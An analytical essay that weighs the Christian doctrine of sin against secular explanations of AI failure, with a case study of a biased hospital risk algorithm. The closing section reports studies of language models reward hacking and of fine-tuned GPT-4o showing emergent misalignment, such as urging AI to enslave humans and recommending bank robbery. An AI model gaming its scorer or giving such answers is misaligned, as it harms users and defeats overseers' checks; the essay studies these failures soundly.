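# What the doctrine of sin adds to secular explanations of AI failure

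## What sin-based and secular accounts of AI failure claim

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems fail when, for example, a chatbot repeats the abuse in its training text, a scoring tool ranks one group of people below another without good reason, or a program learns to pass its test without doing what the test was meant to check. Critics usually trace such failures to the data the system learned from, the measure its makers told it to maximise, or the incentives of the companies that built it. Some Christian theologians trace them further back, to sin. They argue that the people who make, use and oversee AI share a disorder of the will, which inclines them to put themselves first and to deceive themselves about doing so, and that this disorder shapes how AI systems turn out.

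This account might add to the secular ones by predicting failures that they do not, or by giving a reason for some step that they leave out. It might instead be only a moral judgement on facts that everyone already accepts. Moral judgement has its uses, but a regulator deciding what to do next would learn nothing from it that a statistician could not provide.

Whether the doctrine of sin adds anything to secular accounts depends mostly on its claim of universal corruption, that no maker, user, auditor or overseer is free of sin. Secular remedies for AI failure nearly always end with a check, such as cleaning the data, reviewing the measure or auditing the firm. If the fault that spoiled the system also affects the checkers, the check may fail for the same reason. If it affects them only slightly, the doctrine adds little to ordinary quality control.

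*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) gives a wholly secular version of the theologians' idea, in which human traits such as bias, prejudice and deception can enter an AI system through its training data or algorithms. The paper recommends responsible human oversight, especially because these traits have persisted in every human generation so far. But the overseers are human too, so the persistence of these traits is also a reason to doubt that oversight will work. It may still work, perhaps because people spot other people's bias more easily than their own, but the case for oversight has to explain why.

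### Original sin and its reach

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sin in Christian Thought* (2021) uses "sin" for wicked acts, for a disposition to act badly, and for a state that people are in before they act. Original sin is a state of this kind. According to the doctrine, all people are born with a disordered will that inclines them to put themselves first. Augustine (354–430), a bishop in Roman North Africa, gave the doctrine the form that the Western churches adopted. The theologian Jesse Couenhoven, whose reading the encyclopedia follows, finds five claims in Augustine: the first humans sinned; the rest of humanity shared in that sin; everyone therefore inherits both a guilt and a fault; human nature suffers a penalty for it; and the inheritance passes from one generation to the next.

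Pelagius denied that humans inherit sin from the fall of Adam and Eve, but the councils of Carthage (418) and Orange (529) sided with his opponent Augustine. Judaism and Islam reject the doctrine of inherited sin altogether. Many Christians believe that humans inherit a fault from Adam but not guilt for his sin. The Catholic Catechism and much of the Orthodox tradition take this position, and very few philosophers now defend inherited guilt.

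The dispute over inherited guilt hardly matters for AI, because theologians who write about AI need only the claim that people inherit a will inclined to sin. Someone can accept that claim while rejecting both inherited guilt and the story of Eden. The traditional exemptions from original sin do not cover anyone who audits AI systems. Haratine, in *Sin*, counts at most four exempt humans: Adam, Eve, Jesus and, chiefly for Catholics, the Virgin Mary. The church cannot serve as a neutral inspector either, since the Catholic theologian Karl Rahner, in Haratine's account, insisted that the church itself is presently sinful.

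The Reformed churches, which go back to John Calvin, speak of total depravity, by which theologians mean that sin affects the whole person, not that everybody is as wicked as possible. McKenzie (2021), in *Sons of Disobedience and their Machines*, quotes the definition by the Reformed theologian Anthony Hoekema, who called it "pervasive depravity". In Hoekema's definition, corruption extends to every part of human nature, to reason and will as well as appetite, and nobody by nature has love of God as the motive of their life.

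On the Reformed view, sin distorts people's reasoning as well as their appetites, which theologians call the noetic effect of sin, from the Greek for mind. This matters for oversight because appointing calm and reasonable inspectors would not be enough to ensure sound results. A clever inspector may simply find better arguments for what suits them. The philosopher Merold Westphal has proposed a law that the more a subject matters to how people live, the less able they are to think about it undistorted by sinful desire. Westphal chiefly had thought about God in view, and applying the law to safety reviews is a stretch. If it does apply, it predicts that reviewers will reason worse as their own stakes go up. Such predictions are rare in this literature, but this one is not distinctive to the doctrine, since psychologists who study motivated reasoning (arguing towards the conclusion one wants)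 would expect much the same.

Paul Copan holds that people sin inevitably but not necessarily. Nobody has to commit any particular sin, but given enough opportunities everyone commits some. Paul Franks objects that a person who made only one morally significant choice in a lifetime would then have to sin in it, which contradicts the claim that no particular sin is inevitable. One way to answer this objection is to treat inevitability as a matter of probability, which comes close to Richard Swinburne's view that sinful acts are "almost unavoidable". If a person has a 1% chance of a self-favouring lapse in each decision, the chance of at least one lapse over 500 independent decisions is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99%. On this reading, a single audit, whether honest or crooked, is almost no evidence for or against the doctrine of sin, and only long records could test it.

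### Finitude

People also make mistakes without being selfish, because their knowledge and perspective are limited. Theologians call the limits of human knowledge and power finitude, and many distinguish it from sin. Reinhold Niebuhr (1892–1971), an American Protestant theologian, made this distinction central to *The Nature and Destiny of Man* (1941). He argued that human beings are anxious because they are limited and also free enough to recognize it. This anxiety is not yet sin, but it tempts them to hide their limits, above all by claiming that a partial view is complete. Niebuhr also held that all people are equally sinners but not equally guilty, so a swindler can be guiltier than an inattentive clerk.

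An engineer whose system misses a rare disease because the data held no cases of it has made a mistake, but one who half suspects the gap and assures the hospital that the testing was thorough has misled them.

How people respond when someone points out their errors is better evidence of whether ignorance or self-interest caused them than whom the errors benefit. Errors from self-interest should mostly benefit the person who makes them, while errors from ignorance should sometimes help that person and sometimes hurt them. That is roughly right, but ignorance also produces one-sided errors, because people know their own circumstances best and so tend to overlook other people's needs. A designer who has never been poor may forget the poor without any wish to gain by it. Once someone points out the gap, a merely ignorant person no longer has that excuse and usually corrects the error.

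Not all theologians separate finitude from sin where Niebuhr did. Augustine's inherited fault, as Couenhoven reads it, combines disordered desire with ignorance. Marilyn McCord Adams goes further and locates sin in the distance between God and any finite creature. If she is right, sin is present wherever people are, and no record of AI failures could count for or against it. *The Image and the Idol*, a Church Life Journal essay on AI bias, keeps finitude and sin apart. It argues that everyone must simplify reality in order to act, so everyone is "biased" in a sense that deserves no blame. Without such a separation, we cannot ask whether sin explains anything that ordinary human limits do not.

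### How theologians apply the doctrine to AI

In *Using sin and artificial intelligence for mutual illumination in crisis* (2025), the Norwegian Lutheran theologian Gunnar Innerdal asks whether human sinfulness must shape AI systems or whether AI might bypass it. He expects it to shape them, and bases his argument on bias and what he calls goal misdirection.

Innerdal distinguishes statistical bias from moral bias. Data are statistically biased when they describe the world inaccurately. Moral bias means treating individuals as better or worse than they deserve because of the group they belong to, and even perfectly accurate data can feed it. People have generally learned not to suspect someone of a crime merely because that person's group has a high crime rate, but AI systems have not. Deleting the variables for race or gender doesn't help much because, as Innerdal reports from the philosopher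 Shannon Vallor, a system can rebuild the pattern from the rest of the data. A secular account could make all of these points. Innerdal turns to theology to explain why people build such systems. Following the theologian Jordan Wales, he sees in them a desire for control that treats people as simpler than they are, which resembles the sin of pride. He adds sloth, the wish to skip necessary work, and mentions student essays with invented bibliographies.

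This may be true of many developers. But Innerdal infers the motive from the product, and an overworked team with a small budget would make the same product. To tell the two cases apart, we would need to know what the team did when it had the time and money to do better.

Goal misdirection concerns the reward function, the formula that scores a system's behaviour during training. Innerdal borrows the physicist Inga Strümke's example of a medical program that is 99.5% accurate at predicting a disease affecting 0.5% of people. A program that answered "no" for every patient would be just as accurate and would help none of the sick. Innerdal connects this kind of failure with *hamartia*, a New Testament word for sin that originally meant missing the mark, and suggests that sin often arises when people fail to reach goals that were good in themselves. He also draws on Luther's image of the sinner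 as someone curved inward, whose wants crowd out everyone else.

The idea of sin as missing the mark also covers honest failure. Innerdal acknowledges this problem, granting that a limited capacity to find good goals is not sinful in itself and that the border between the limits of knowledge and the effects of sin is hard to draw. He then attributes much of the harm to sinful structures in social relations, with foreign aid and wars to spread democracy as his examples. Catholic writers use the term "structures of sin" for institutions and habits that keep producing injustice whatever each person in them intends. Only the curved-inward idea could add something to a secular explanation. Secular reasoning is enough to explain why a program that always answers "no" scores 99.5%. The doctrine would begin to help if the makers understood that the figure was meaningless and advertised it anyway,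 but Innerdal gives no such case. A secular ethicist would also give his practical advice, which is to be cautious about goals and to involve the humanities in setting them.

Stephen Driscoll, who works for a Christian student organisation in Canberra, recalls in *AI and the doctrine of sin* (2025) that the computer scientist Yann LeCun and the philosopher Nick Bostrom both expected AI to lack destructive passions unless someone built them in. Nobody did, but early chatbots were still racist and abusive because their developers had trained them on the internet. Driscoll calls language models an "immense, billion-dollar test of the doctrine of total depravity" and says the results were predictable.

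Training a model to imitate the open internet is a flawed test of total depravity, because someone who had never heard of the doctrine would also expect the model to pick up how people behave online. The doctrine holds that sin affects every part of human nature, so a fairer test would use text that people wrote carefully and with decent motives, and check whether self-serving habits still appeared.

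Driscoll's more interesting arguments concern attempts at repair. To clean up their chatbots, developers pay people to rate the answers and train the system towards high ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Driscoll thinks this teaches a system only to simulate virtue, because the raters reward what they like to hear. When he asked a chatbot to summarise a talk on sin and the cross, it left out both, which he attributes to people-pleasing rather than a failure of understanding. One anecdote cannot settle that, and his explanation is in any case the secular one, that the system was agreeable because it had been rewarded for being agreeable. He also argues that training a model to follow a list of written principles (so-called constitutional training) will falter, because the principles also come from sinful minds. This is a claim about the people correcting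 the system, but it needs sharpening, since people with limited knowledge would write bad rules even without sin. If sin is what spoils the rules, the flaws in them should tend to suit the people who wrote them.

McKenzie, writing from Liberty University, an evangelical institution, makes the largest claims. He proposes that programmers transmit their depravity to AI through the programming, and that a machine that imitates human thought imitates a fallen creature. He wrote about a year before ChatGPT's release and offers no mechanism by which a programmer's selfishness enters the code. Driscoll's version improves on this by tracing the vices to the training text. Much of McKenzie's paper concerns the concentration of power. He argues that a few companies and states control the means of mass surveillance and convincing forgery, while everyone else depends on them much as peasants depended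 on feudal lords. He quotes Lord Acton's remark that power tends to corrupt. In a footnote, he writes that human sin will "almost certainly guarantee a hostile AI", either because its owners use it for domination or because the machine, corrupted when it was made, rebels against them. The only hope he sees is for Christ to transform the soul.

Other Christian writers make briefer comparisons. AI and Faith, which publishes on religion and technology, likens sin to a skewed dataset. Skewed predictions shape decisions, and those decisions add more skewed data. Data scientists already know this feedback loop well without the comparison. On a recording from The Gospel Coalition, an evangelical network, Christopher Watkin discusses DeepMind's motto about solving intelligence first and then everything else, and doubts that intelligence can solve sin. His doubt implies a testable claim, that more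 capable systems will not automatically behave better. Secular writers have reached the same conclusion. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that intelligence and goals can vary independently, so a very capable system might have almost any goal.

### The secular accounts

The phrase "bias in, bias out" expresses the critique that a system trained on records of an unjust past will reproduce that past. The legal scholar Sandra Mayson used it as the title of a 2019 article on predicting crime, in which she argued that any method of prediction, human or algorithmic, projects past inequalities into the future. The result does not depend on the makers' character, so even a saint who trained a hiring tool on forty years of discriminatory hiring would get a discriminatory tool. Microsoft's chatbot Tay is a faster example of the same process, as it began producing extremist statements shortly after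 its launch in 2016.

Another secular account starts from the fact that makers often cannot measure what they care about, so they pick a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a proxy stops tracking its target once someone optimises it. Test scores, for example, reflect learning tolerably well until schools teach to the test. In AI the more general term is misspecification, a gap between the objective a system is given and what its makers want. One result is reward hacking, where the system scores well on the training signal without doing the intended task. Hard optimisation pushes the system towards the places where the proxy and the target differ, so a small gap can do a lot of damage.

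Innerdal quotes with approval Strümke's argument that, because our understanding of the world is incomplete, we cannot in principle formulate goals that we can be certain we want. Like original sin, this limitation applies to everyone, including auditors. Strümke's argument implies that everybody misspecifies goals, but nothing in it suggests that they do so in their own favour.

The remaining secular account is about incentives. A principal-agent problem, in economics, arises when one person (the principal) relies on another (the agent) to act for them, and the agent has different interests and better information. For example, a hospital that buys a diagnostic system cannot see how carefully the vendor tested it, and the vendor gains from the sale either way. One would therefore expect some vendors to test less carefully than they should. The standard remedies either give the buyer more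 information, through disclosure and inspection, or change the vendor's interests, through payment by results and liability for harm.

The economic account comes closest to the theological one. The economist's agent is about as selfish as Augustine's sinner, and both are meant to describe everyone. In the simple models, an agent wants money or leisure, knows when it is cheating, and stops when cheating no longer pays. The sinner also wants to have been right all along and to belong to the better sort of people, and sincerely believes their own excuses. Disclosure rules and better contracts ought to work on someone who is only deceiving the customer. If the doctrine of sin makes its own prediction about AI, it is probably that these measures will work less well on people who are also deceiving themselves, because they see nothing to disclose.

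### Weak, middle and strong claims of universal corruption

Writers on AI and sin shift between claims of very different strength. The weak claim is that everyone sometimes errs in their own favour. This is surely true, and the arithmetic of the 500 decisions shows how little it takes to make it true. Psychologists have studied this habit for decades as self-serving bias. Someone designing an audit would learn from the weak claim only not to assume that the auditor is perfect.

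In the middle form, everyone errs in their own favour often enough that unchecked power goes wrong. Acton's remark belongs here because he wrote only that power "tends to" corrupt. Christian realism, the political theology linked with Niebuhr, also belongs here because it holds that sin makes checks on every power necessary. On this view, a safety team that answers to nobody is likely to drift towards its own interests, even if its members are sincere and well paid for being strict. A regulator overseeing the team is likely to drift too, unless somebody oversees the regulator.

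The strong form of the sin-based claim is that no human arrangement can keep the damage within tolerable bounds. McKenzie's footnote and conclusion amount to this. Driscoll's claim that written rules will falter leans the same way, though he also hopes for humility and for good uses of the technology. But some arrangements do keep the damage within bounds. If the doctrine is true, everyone who works in commercial aviation is a sinner, yet passengers rarely die in crashes. A defender might answer that crashes are public and hurt airlines, whereas the harms of AI can stay hidden while its makers prosper. That is a fair reply, but it gives up the strong form of the claim, because whether corruption gets out of hand would then depend on visibility and incentives, which institutions can change.

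The strong form also raises a problem for McKenzie's own remedy. Innerdal's Lutheran tradition teaches that even the most devout believers bear the marks of sin all their lives. If so, a company staffed entirely by converts would need auditing like any other.

Universal selfishness also does not imply that all checks fail together. Suppose that three reviewers each miss one serious flaw in ten. If they miss flaws independently, one flaw in a thousand gets past all of them. If they all miss the same flaws for the same reason, one in ten does. This is correlated failure, in which several checks fail together because they share a cause. A corruption that reaches everybody need not be such a cause, because people who each favour themselves do not thereby favour one another. A firm's rival, for example, gains from finding the firm's mistakes. James Madison argued for the separation of powers in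 *The Federalist* on the ground that ambition must be made to counteract ambition, which relies on everybody being somewhat corrupt. A believer in the middle form should worry about checkers whose interests coincide, for instance because they all benefit if the system ships. The middle form therefore supports choosing checkers who would lose by agreeing, rather than simply adding more checks.

### Telling the accounts apart

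Any particular AI failure will probably have several causes at once. Five questions help to sort them:

- Do the errors favour the makers or the checkers? Errors that fall at random, or against the people responsible, suggest ignorance or a bad measure. (As above, a lean by itself proves rather little.)
- Do they persist once known? Some errors survive discovery for dull reasons, such as the cost of new data, so one has to look at whether people correct them when correction is cheap.
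- Do they persist once incentives are repaired? This matters most for separating sin from the principal-agent problem.
- Do the checkers fail in the same way, even when they have different data and different paymasters?
- Does the account recommend a step the others do not?

The table gives rough expectations. The last column uses the middle form of universal corruption, because the weak form predicts almost nothing and the strong form predicts failure everywhere.

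| | Bias in, bias out | Goodhart and misspecification | Corrupted incentives | Universal corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the errors favour | Whoever the old records favoured | Nobody in particular; whatever scores well | Whoever is paid or better informed | Makers and checkers, even unpaid |
| Once known | Shrink with better data | Shrink with a better measure, then reappear elsewhere | Stay while they pay | People excuse them and correct them late |
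| Once incentives are repaired | No change | No change | Mostly stop | Shrink, but a self-favouring remainder stays |
| Whether checkers fail alike | If they share the data | If they share the measure | If they share the paymaster | Yes, wherever agreeing suits them all |
| Recommended step | Repair the records | Several measures, less pressure on each | Change pay, liability and disclosure | Opposed checkers, none of them final |

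The recommendations overlap more than the predictions do. An economist would readily accept opposed checkers and might object only to "none of them final", because each further layer costs money and eventually costs more than the losses it prevents. A theologian who holds the middle form should care about cost too, but has a reason to distrust a checker whose incentives look clean, which the economist, at least in theory, does not.

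Theologians and economists can both explain away results that don't fit their accounts. If bad incentives completely explain a failure, a theologian can reply that sinners set up the incentives. That might be true, but it only adds an earlier cause, without changing the prediction or the remedy. If a self-favouring error persists however people are paid, an economist can reply that the person must have been protecting a reputation, a friend or a career. Incentives defined that broadly can explain anything anybody does. The comparison is fair only if, before the incentives change, the economist names the ones that matter and the theologian agrees to attribute to sin only what the data, the measure and the named incentives don't explain.

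## A hospital algorithm that used cost as a measure of illness

In the 2010s, many American health systems used commercial software to decide which patients should get extra help, such as dedicated nurses, additional appointments and someone to coordinate their treatment. This help was expensive, so the health systems wanted to reserve it for the people with the greatest needs, and the software scored every patient to identify them. By industry estimates, tools of this kind scored about 200 million people a year in the United States.

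*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and colleagues, 2019) showed that one of the most widely used of these tools systematically underrated the needs of Black patients. Outside researchers usually have to guess why a commercial algorithm goes wrong, but this team could trace the error to its source because they had the algorithm's inputs, its predictions, the quantity it was designed to predict and the patients' medical records.

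### What the algorithm predicted

The data covered 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Each year, the program used a patient's insurance claims from the previous year, including diagnoses, procedures, drugs and costs, but not race, to predict the patient's total medical spending in the coming year. Developers call the quantity that a program learns to predict its label. The hospital automatically put patients above the 97th percentile forward for the extra help and asked the primary care doctors of those above the 55th to consider it.

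Spending partly reflects illness, since sick people use more care, but it understated how sick Black patients were compared with white patients. Black patients in the sample cost more on average, $8,442 a year against $7,540, and had more chronic illnesses. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less. Kusner and Loftus (2020) point out in *The long road to fairer algorithms* that treatment people cannot get is by definition cheaper. All the patients had insurance, and Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other reasons for the gap, such as poor transport, jobs and childcare that leave no time for appointments, distrust of the health system, and doctors who judge Black patients' pain differently.

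To measure the bias, Obermeyer and colleagues asked whether patients with the same score went on to have the same outcome on average, whatever their race. If R is the score and Y the outcome, an unbiased score satisfies

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, white].

Black and white patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs ($5,147 and $4,995 at the median score), but the Black patients were sicker. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had worse diabetes, hypertension, anaemia and kidney failure than white patients with the same score.

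An honest auditor who tested the program for racial bias by comparing predicted with actual costs would therefore have passed it.

### Changing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues first estimated the size of the error by simulation. They replaced the healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The Black share of patients the hospital selected automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, information that no program could have in advance, so a better program would not achieve 46.5%.

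They then trained three new programs, identical except for the label, on the hospital's data and tested them on patients who were not in the training data. The table describes the patients each program ranked above the 97th percentile.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
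| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three programs did a reasonable job of finding expensive and sick patients, but the label nearly doubled the Black share of the group.

After their analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated it on about 3.7 million insured patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. In a joint test on stored data, a label that combined health with cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. When the study came out, the researchers were working with the manufacturer, unpaid, to build the improvement into a later version.

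### Whom the error suited

If those who pay for care had pursued their own interests more competently, the program would have been less biased. Saving money was one aim of the extra help, and an insurer might well have asked for a score that finds expensive patients. But the extra help saves money mainly by preventing the crises that put people in hospital, so an insurer set on saving money should have wanted a program that predicted avoidable costs. The program trained to predict total costs captured 18.7% of avoidable costs, against 21.5% for one trained to predict avoidable costs, and it identified fewer Black patients.

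Convenience better explains the choice of cost. Insurers already had cost data in a tidy form, and non-profit hospitals, academic groups and government agencies were using it too. Innerdal might see sloth here, and perhaps there was some, but conscientious analysts also use the data they have.

In 2016 the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one, and it also judged their accuracy by how well they predicted costs. This is a correlated failure, and the shared measure is enough to explain it. Even an actuary with no self-interest would have reached the same verdict using that measure.

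Doctors were another check, and they had more information than the score gave them. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who eventually enrolled. Picking patients at random within each band of scores, at the same enrolment rates, would have given 18.3%. The researchers credit the doctors with correcting a small part of the bias, though their test (P = 0.83) could not distinguish this difference from chance. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have given 26.9%, so the doctors could have corrected far more of the bias than they did. Raicu's *On Biased Humans and Algorithms* mentions studies in which people were reluctant to override an algorithm's decisions. Overwork or indifference would produce the same result, and the enrolment figures cannot distinguish among the three.

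The strongest evidence here for a self-favouring blindness is that researchers had known for at least two decades that the health system spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs. Anyone who considered that finding alongside the cost label could have foreseen the bias, and the people it harmed had little say in choosing the label. Still, when outsiders showed the manufacturer what its label did, it checked and confirmed the result and helped look for a remedy, without anyone first changing its pay or legal liability. The threat of bad publicity may have helped, since the researchers had a damaging result to publish. But under the middle form of universal corruption we would expect excuses and delay, and the study records neither from this company.

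Fixing the algorithm also didn't require anyone to repent. The researchers kept the same patients, inputs and training method and changed only the label, which would have worked just as well however proud the manufacturer was. The case supports the secular explanation, a badly chosen measure, more than any other. It doesn't quite fit Goodhart's law, because cost was already a misleading measure of illness for Black patients before anyone optimised for it.

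### Mayson on predicting from an unequal past

The cost label carried a past inequality into new decisions, as the phrase "bias in, bias out" would suggest. Mayson's *Bias In, Bias Out* is about criminal justice, where police, judges and parole boards use scores to estimate who will commit a crime. She compares prediction to a mirror held up to the past. If police arrested Black people more often than white people in the years the data cover, an accurate forecast of arrests will show the same difference in the future. The racial disparity therefore depends mainly on which event the forecaster chooses to predict.

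She thinks the popular remedies don't address this. Removing race and everything closely correlated with it cannot eliminate the disparity without ruining the forecast's accuracy, and the hospital's program didn't use race as an input. Another remedy adjusts the scores so that errors are equally common in each group, which will probably require different thresholds for different races. In her example, a court might classify white defendants as high-risk at a 15% chance of rearrest and Black defendants at 25%, so a defendant with a 20% chance would be high-risk if he were white but not if he were Black.

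Mayson argues that abandoning algorithms would hand the prediction back to judges, who usually try to predict the same events from much the same facts, with their own prejudices added. Judges may not know why they reached a decision, whereas outsiders can examine most algorithms. Someone who believes that all human judgement is corrupt therefore has a reason to prefer decisions that leave a record, even if the software behind them has inherited the same faults. Mayson admits that the evidence that algorithms are more accurate than judges is not conclusive, and that an algorithm can do damage much more widely than a bad judge can.

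She recommends that officials say which risk matters, and that they not use a prediction of it to justify coercion if the data cannot measure it without racial distortion. They should not predict "any arrest" in place of serious crime because arrests are easy to count. She also recommends that researchers use algorithms to find out where disparities come from. Where a risk is real, she thinks the default response should be support, such as housing, work or treatment, instead of detention.

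As an example of support, Mayson describes a Philadelphia court programme for people leaving prison with a medium to high risk of violent reoffending. Of all its participants, 15% were rearrested or had their parole revoked, compared with 35.8% of similar people outside it. These figures are encouraging but not conclusive, because they come from the judges' annual report and Mayson discloses that she volunteered with the programme.

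The hospital case shows that offering support instead of punishment is not enough. A high score already brought help, but the program still harmed Black patients by failing to select them. Mayson's other recommendation, to be careful about which event to predict, did work. The hospital could follow it because it had diagnoses and laboratory results to compare with the costs. Courts usually have no comparable data, since nobody knows how many crimes people commit without being arrested.

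Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that bias caused by labels can be fixed, which seems right where a better label exists. Even then, some inequality probably remains. A chronic condition enters the records only if the patient sees someone who can diagnose it, so a program that predicts recorded illness will tend to miss patients who rarely see a doctor.

### Theological readings

A common theological view is that AI cannot escape human sin, because it reflects its makers' moral shortcomings even if it isn't evil itself. In the hospital case, the makers chose a poor label, but most of the shortcomings were those of the doctors, employers and public authorities who, over generations, caused Black patients to receive less care. McKenzie's proposal that programmers transmit their own depravity through their programming doesn't fit this case well.

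Jordan Wales discusses the hospital algorithm in his Church Life Journal essay. He starts from Augustine's account of pride as preferring domination to self-giving. On this account, a tool becomes an idol when people cling to it in place of reality and ignore whatever it cannot capture. Designers do this when they choose what to measure and then forget that they made a choice. Users do it when they name a program's output after the thing they hoped to measure and then trust the name. Wales thinks we accept such a program because it gives us the appearance of control.

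This describes the actuaries and doctors rather well, but Wales is wrong about how the error would come to light. He writes that only long-term failures of care and a racial pattern in who received it would reveal the error. Obermeyer and colleagues found it by comparing the algorithm's scores with three years of existing records.

Wales contrasts "case-by-case tweaks" with a theological solution, in which God reveals himself and gives people a new love by which to know the world. For predictive policing, this means that officers should arrive as loving humans who want to serve others, not in search of crime. The equivalent in a hospital might be a doctor who looks past the score to the patient. The gap between 19.2% and 26.9% shows that there was room for this. But the 26.9% came from a second program with a better label, so a tweak could also reach it.

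In *AI and Sin* (Patheos, 2025), the Lutheran theologian Ted Peters reviews a book by Christopher Reilly, who argues that AI encourages acedia, a mixture of sloth and restlessness. Peters suggests instead that AI gives people who are already slothful a new way to express their sloth. He also asks which human values people have in mind when they say that AI should be aligned with human values. The hospital's program was well aligned in the sense that it did what its makers asked, which was to predict spending. It did so accurately, including the inequality in that spending.

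Peters asks a good question, but data scientists ask it too. They call it problem formulation, which means turning a vague aim into something they can measure with data. A doctrine of sin would add that people tend to choose the answer that suits them, but in this case the figures for avoidable costs are evidence against that. Peters spends more time on malicious users and autonomous weapons than on bias, and nobody in the hospital case obviously acted with malice.

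The idea of structures of sin better fits a case without a villain. In *Battling AI Bias*, an article on a Jesuit website, DeCosse and Raicu call bias a manifestation of sin because it denies the equal dignity of persons. They draw on the Catholic theologian Kristin Heyer, who holds that social sin acts on people through the distribution of power, the stories a culture tells, and habits that still leave room for responsibility. In the hospital case, the manufacturer had the power to choose the label, the score seemed objective, and the doctors mostly went along with it.

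DeCosse and Raicu also report a Stanford study from May 2026 of 3.4 million people whose job applications all went through the same hiring software. The researchers concluded that such tools increase racial bias and shut the same people out wherever they apply. Employers were presumably just as sinful before they bought the software, but an applicant rejected by one might have had better luck with another whose prejudices were different, and sharing the software removed that chance. The study is evidence that checks relying on the same tool fail together, whatever one thinks about the people using it.

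DeCosse and Raicu want developers to pilot any system that affects the social safety net, and independent auditors to examine it, before anyone uses it at scale. Raicu had earlier argued, without mentioning sin, that people make subjective choices at every stage of an AI system, so it is misleading to speak of a "human in the loop" only at the end. The case for auditing does not seem to depend on the theology. DeCosse and Raicu also do not ask whether the auditors would share the bias. The people who found the fault in the hospital's program used a different measure from the actuaries, received no money from the manufacturer and had no contact with it until they had finished.

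Mulder (2021), in *Original Sin, Racism, and Epistemologies of Ignorance*, compares racism with original sin because people inherit both without choosing them. Mulder draws on the philosopher Charles Mills's account of white supremacy as a kind of contract. White people are included unless they opt out, benefit whether or not they agree to it, and learn not to see how it works. An analyst who joins a health software company and takes over the cost label is in a similar position. Mills's account may explain why a finding that researchers had known for two decades made so little difference to the industry. It also suggests that people will be most ignorant of what would be awkward for them to know. This is the closest any of these readings comes to a prediction, but the prediction comes from Mills's secular philosophy.

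Even a perfect label would leave access to care unequal. Only 1.3% of the yearly patient records belonged to someone enrolled for extra help, so correcting the label would do little directly for most Black patients. They would still have the same journey to the clinic and the same reasons to distrust it. Mayson and the writers on social sin are more useful here than an account that considers only the label.

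Closing the gap would cost insurers money, because they spend less when patients go without care. An economist would expect them to leave it open until someone pays them to close it. If the middle form of universal corruption is right, some of the gap would remain even after they were paid, and the people responsible would sincerely believe they had done enough.

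## Language models that learned to cheat and then behaved badly elsewhere

The hospital's cost label was a poor measure of illness even before anyone optimised for it. Companies that train language models optimise hard for their measures. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a scorer rates each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Some models learn to fool the scorer instead of doing the task. In 2025 researchers reported that models that had learned one way of cheating could go on to lie, sabotage and recommend crimes in unrelated settings, much as a reader of Augustine might expect of a person.

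### Goodhart's law in numbers

Goodhart's law does not depend on anyone's bad character. Suppose that the score S of each output is its true quality Q plus an error E:

S = Q + E.

Q and E are independent, and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A developer picks an output that scored 3. Because Q and E have the same distribution and count equally towards the score, each contributes 1.5 on average. The output is probably good, but its expected quality is only half its score, because selecting for high scores selects for luck as well as quality.

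On a sin-based account, we would expect the error to lean towards the maker's interest. Suppose that outputs which flatter the maker, perhaps by making a product look finished, get one extra point on average. A flattering output that scores 3 then has an expected quality of (3 − 1)/2 = 1. Flattering outputs are also more likely to score above 3, with a chance of about 7.9% compared with 1.7% for ordinary ones. If the two kinds are equally common to begin with, about 82% of the outputs that score above 3 are flattering.

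Adding graders reduces random error but not a bias they share. If four graders make independent errors, averaging their scores halves the spread of the error, and an output with an average score of 3 has an expected quality of 2.4, compared with 1.5 for a single grader. If all four also favour the maker by one point, a flattering output with the same average score has an expected quality of only 1.6. In these terms, universal corruption is the claim that graders share such a bias and keep some of it even when nobody pays them to be biased.

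A model in training tries many things, and training reinforces whatever best exploits errors in the proxy it is scored on, which results in reward hacking. *Countdown-Code* (2026) attributes this purely to structural incentives, since the model optimises exactly what its developers asked for and the fault lies in the proxy.

Loopholes in coding tests don't obviously benefit the company that makes the model. A program that passes its tests because the expected answers are written into it may improve the company's benchmark results for a while, but it is useless to customers.

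### How the misbehaviour spread

Jan Betley and colleagues released their study as a preprint in 2025, and *Nature* published it in January 2026. They fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks with insecure answers. According to the journal's press summary, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" roughly means showing an intention to harm people or encouraging them to do wrong. For example, when they asked the model for its philosophical thoughts, it suggested that AI should enslave humans.

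The insecure code alone was not enough to cause this. The original study included a control in which users asked for insecure code for educational purposes, and models trained on those examples passed the original tests (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026).

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same spread after training GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, personal finance and other subjects. After learning to give wrong advice on car maintenance, the model answered a request for quick money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Training on correct advice had no such effect. The spread also appeared in a version of GPT-4o without safety training.

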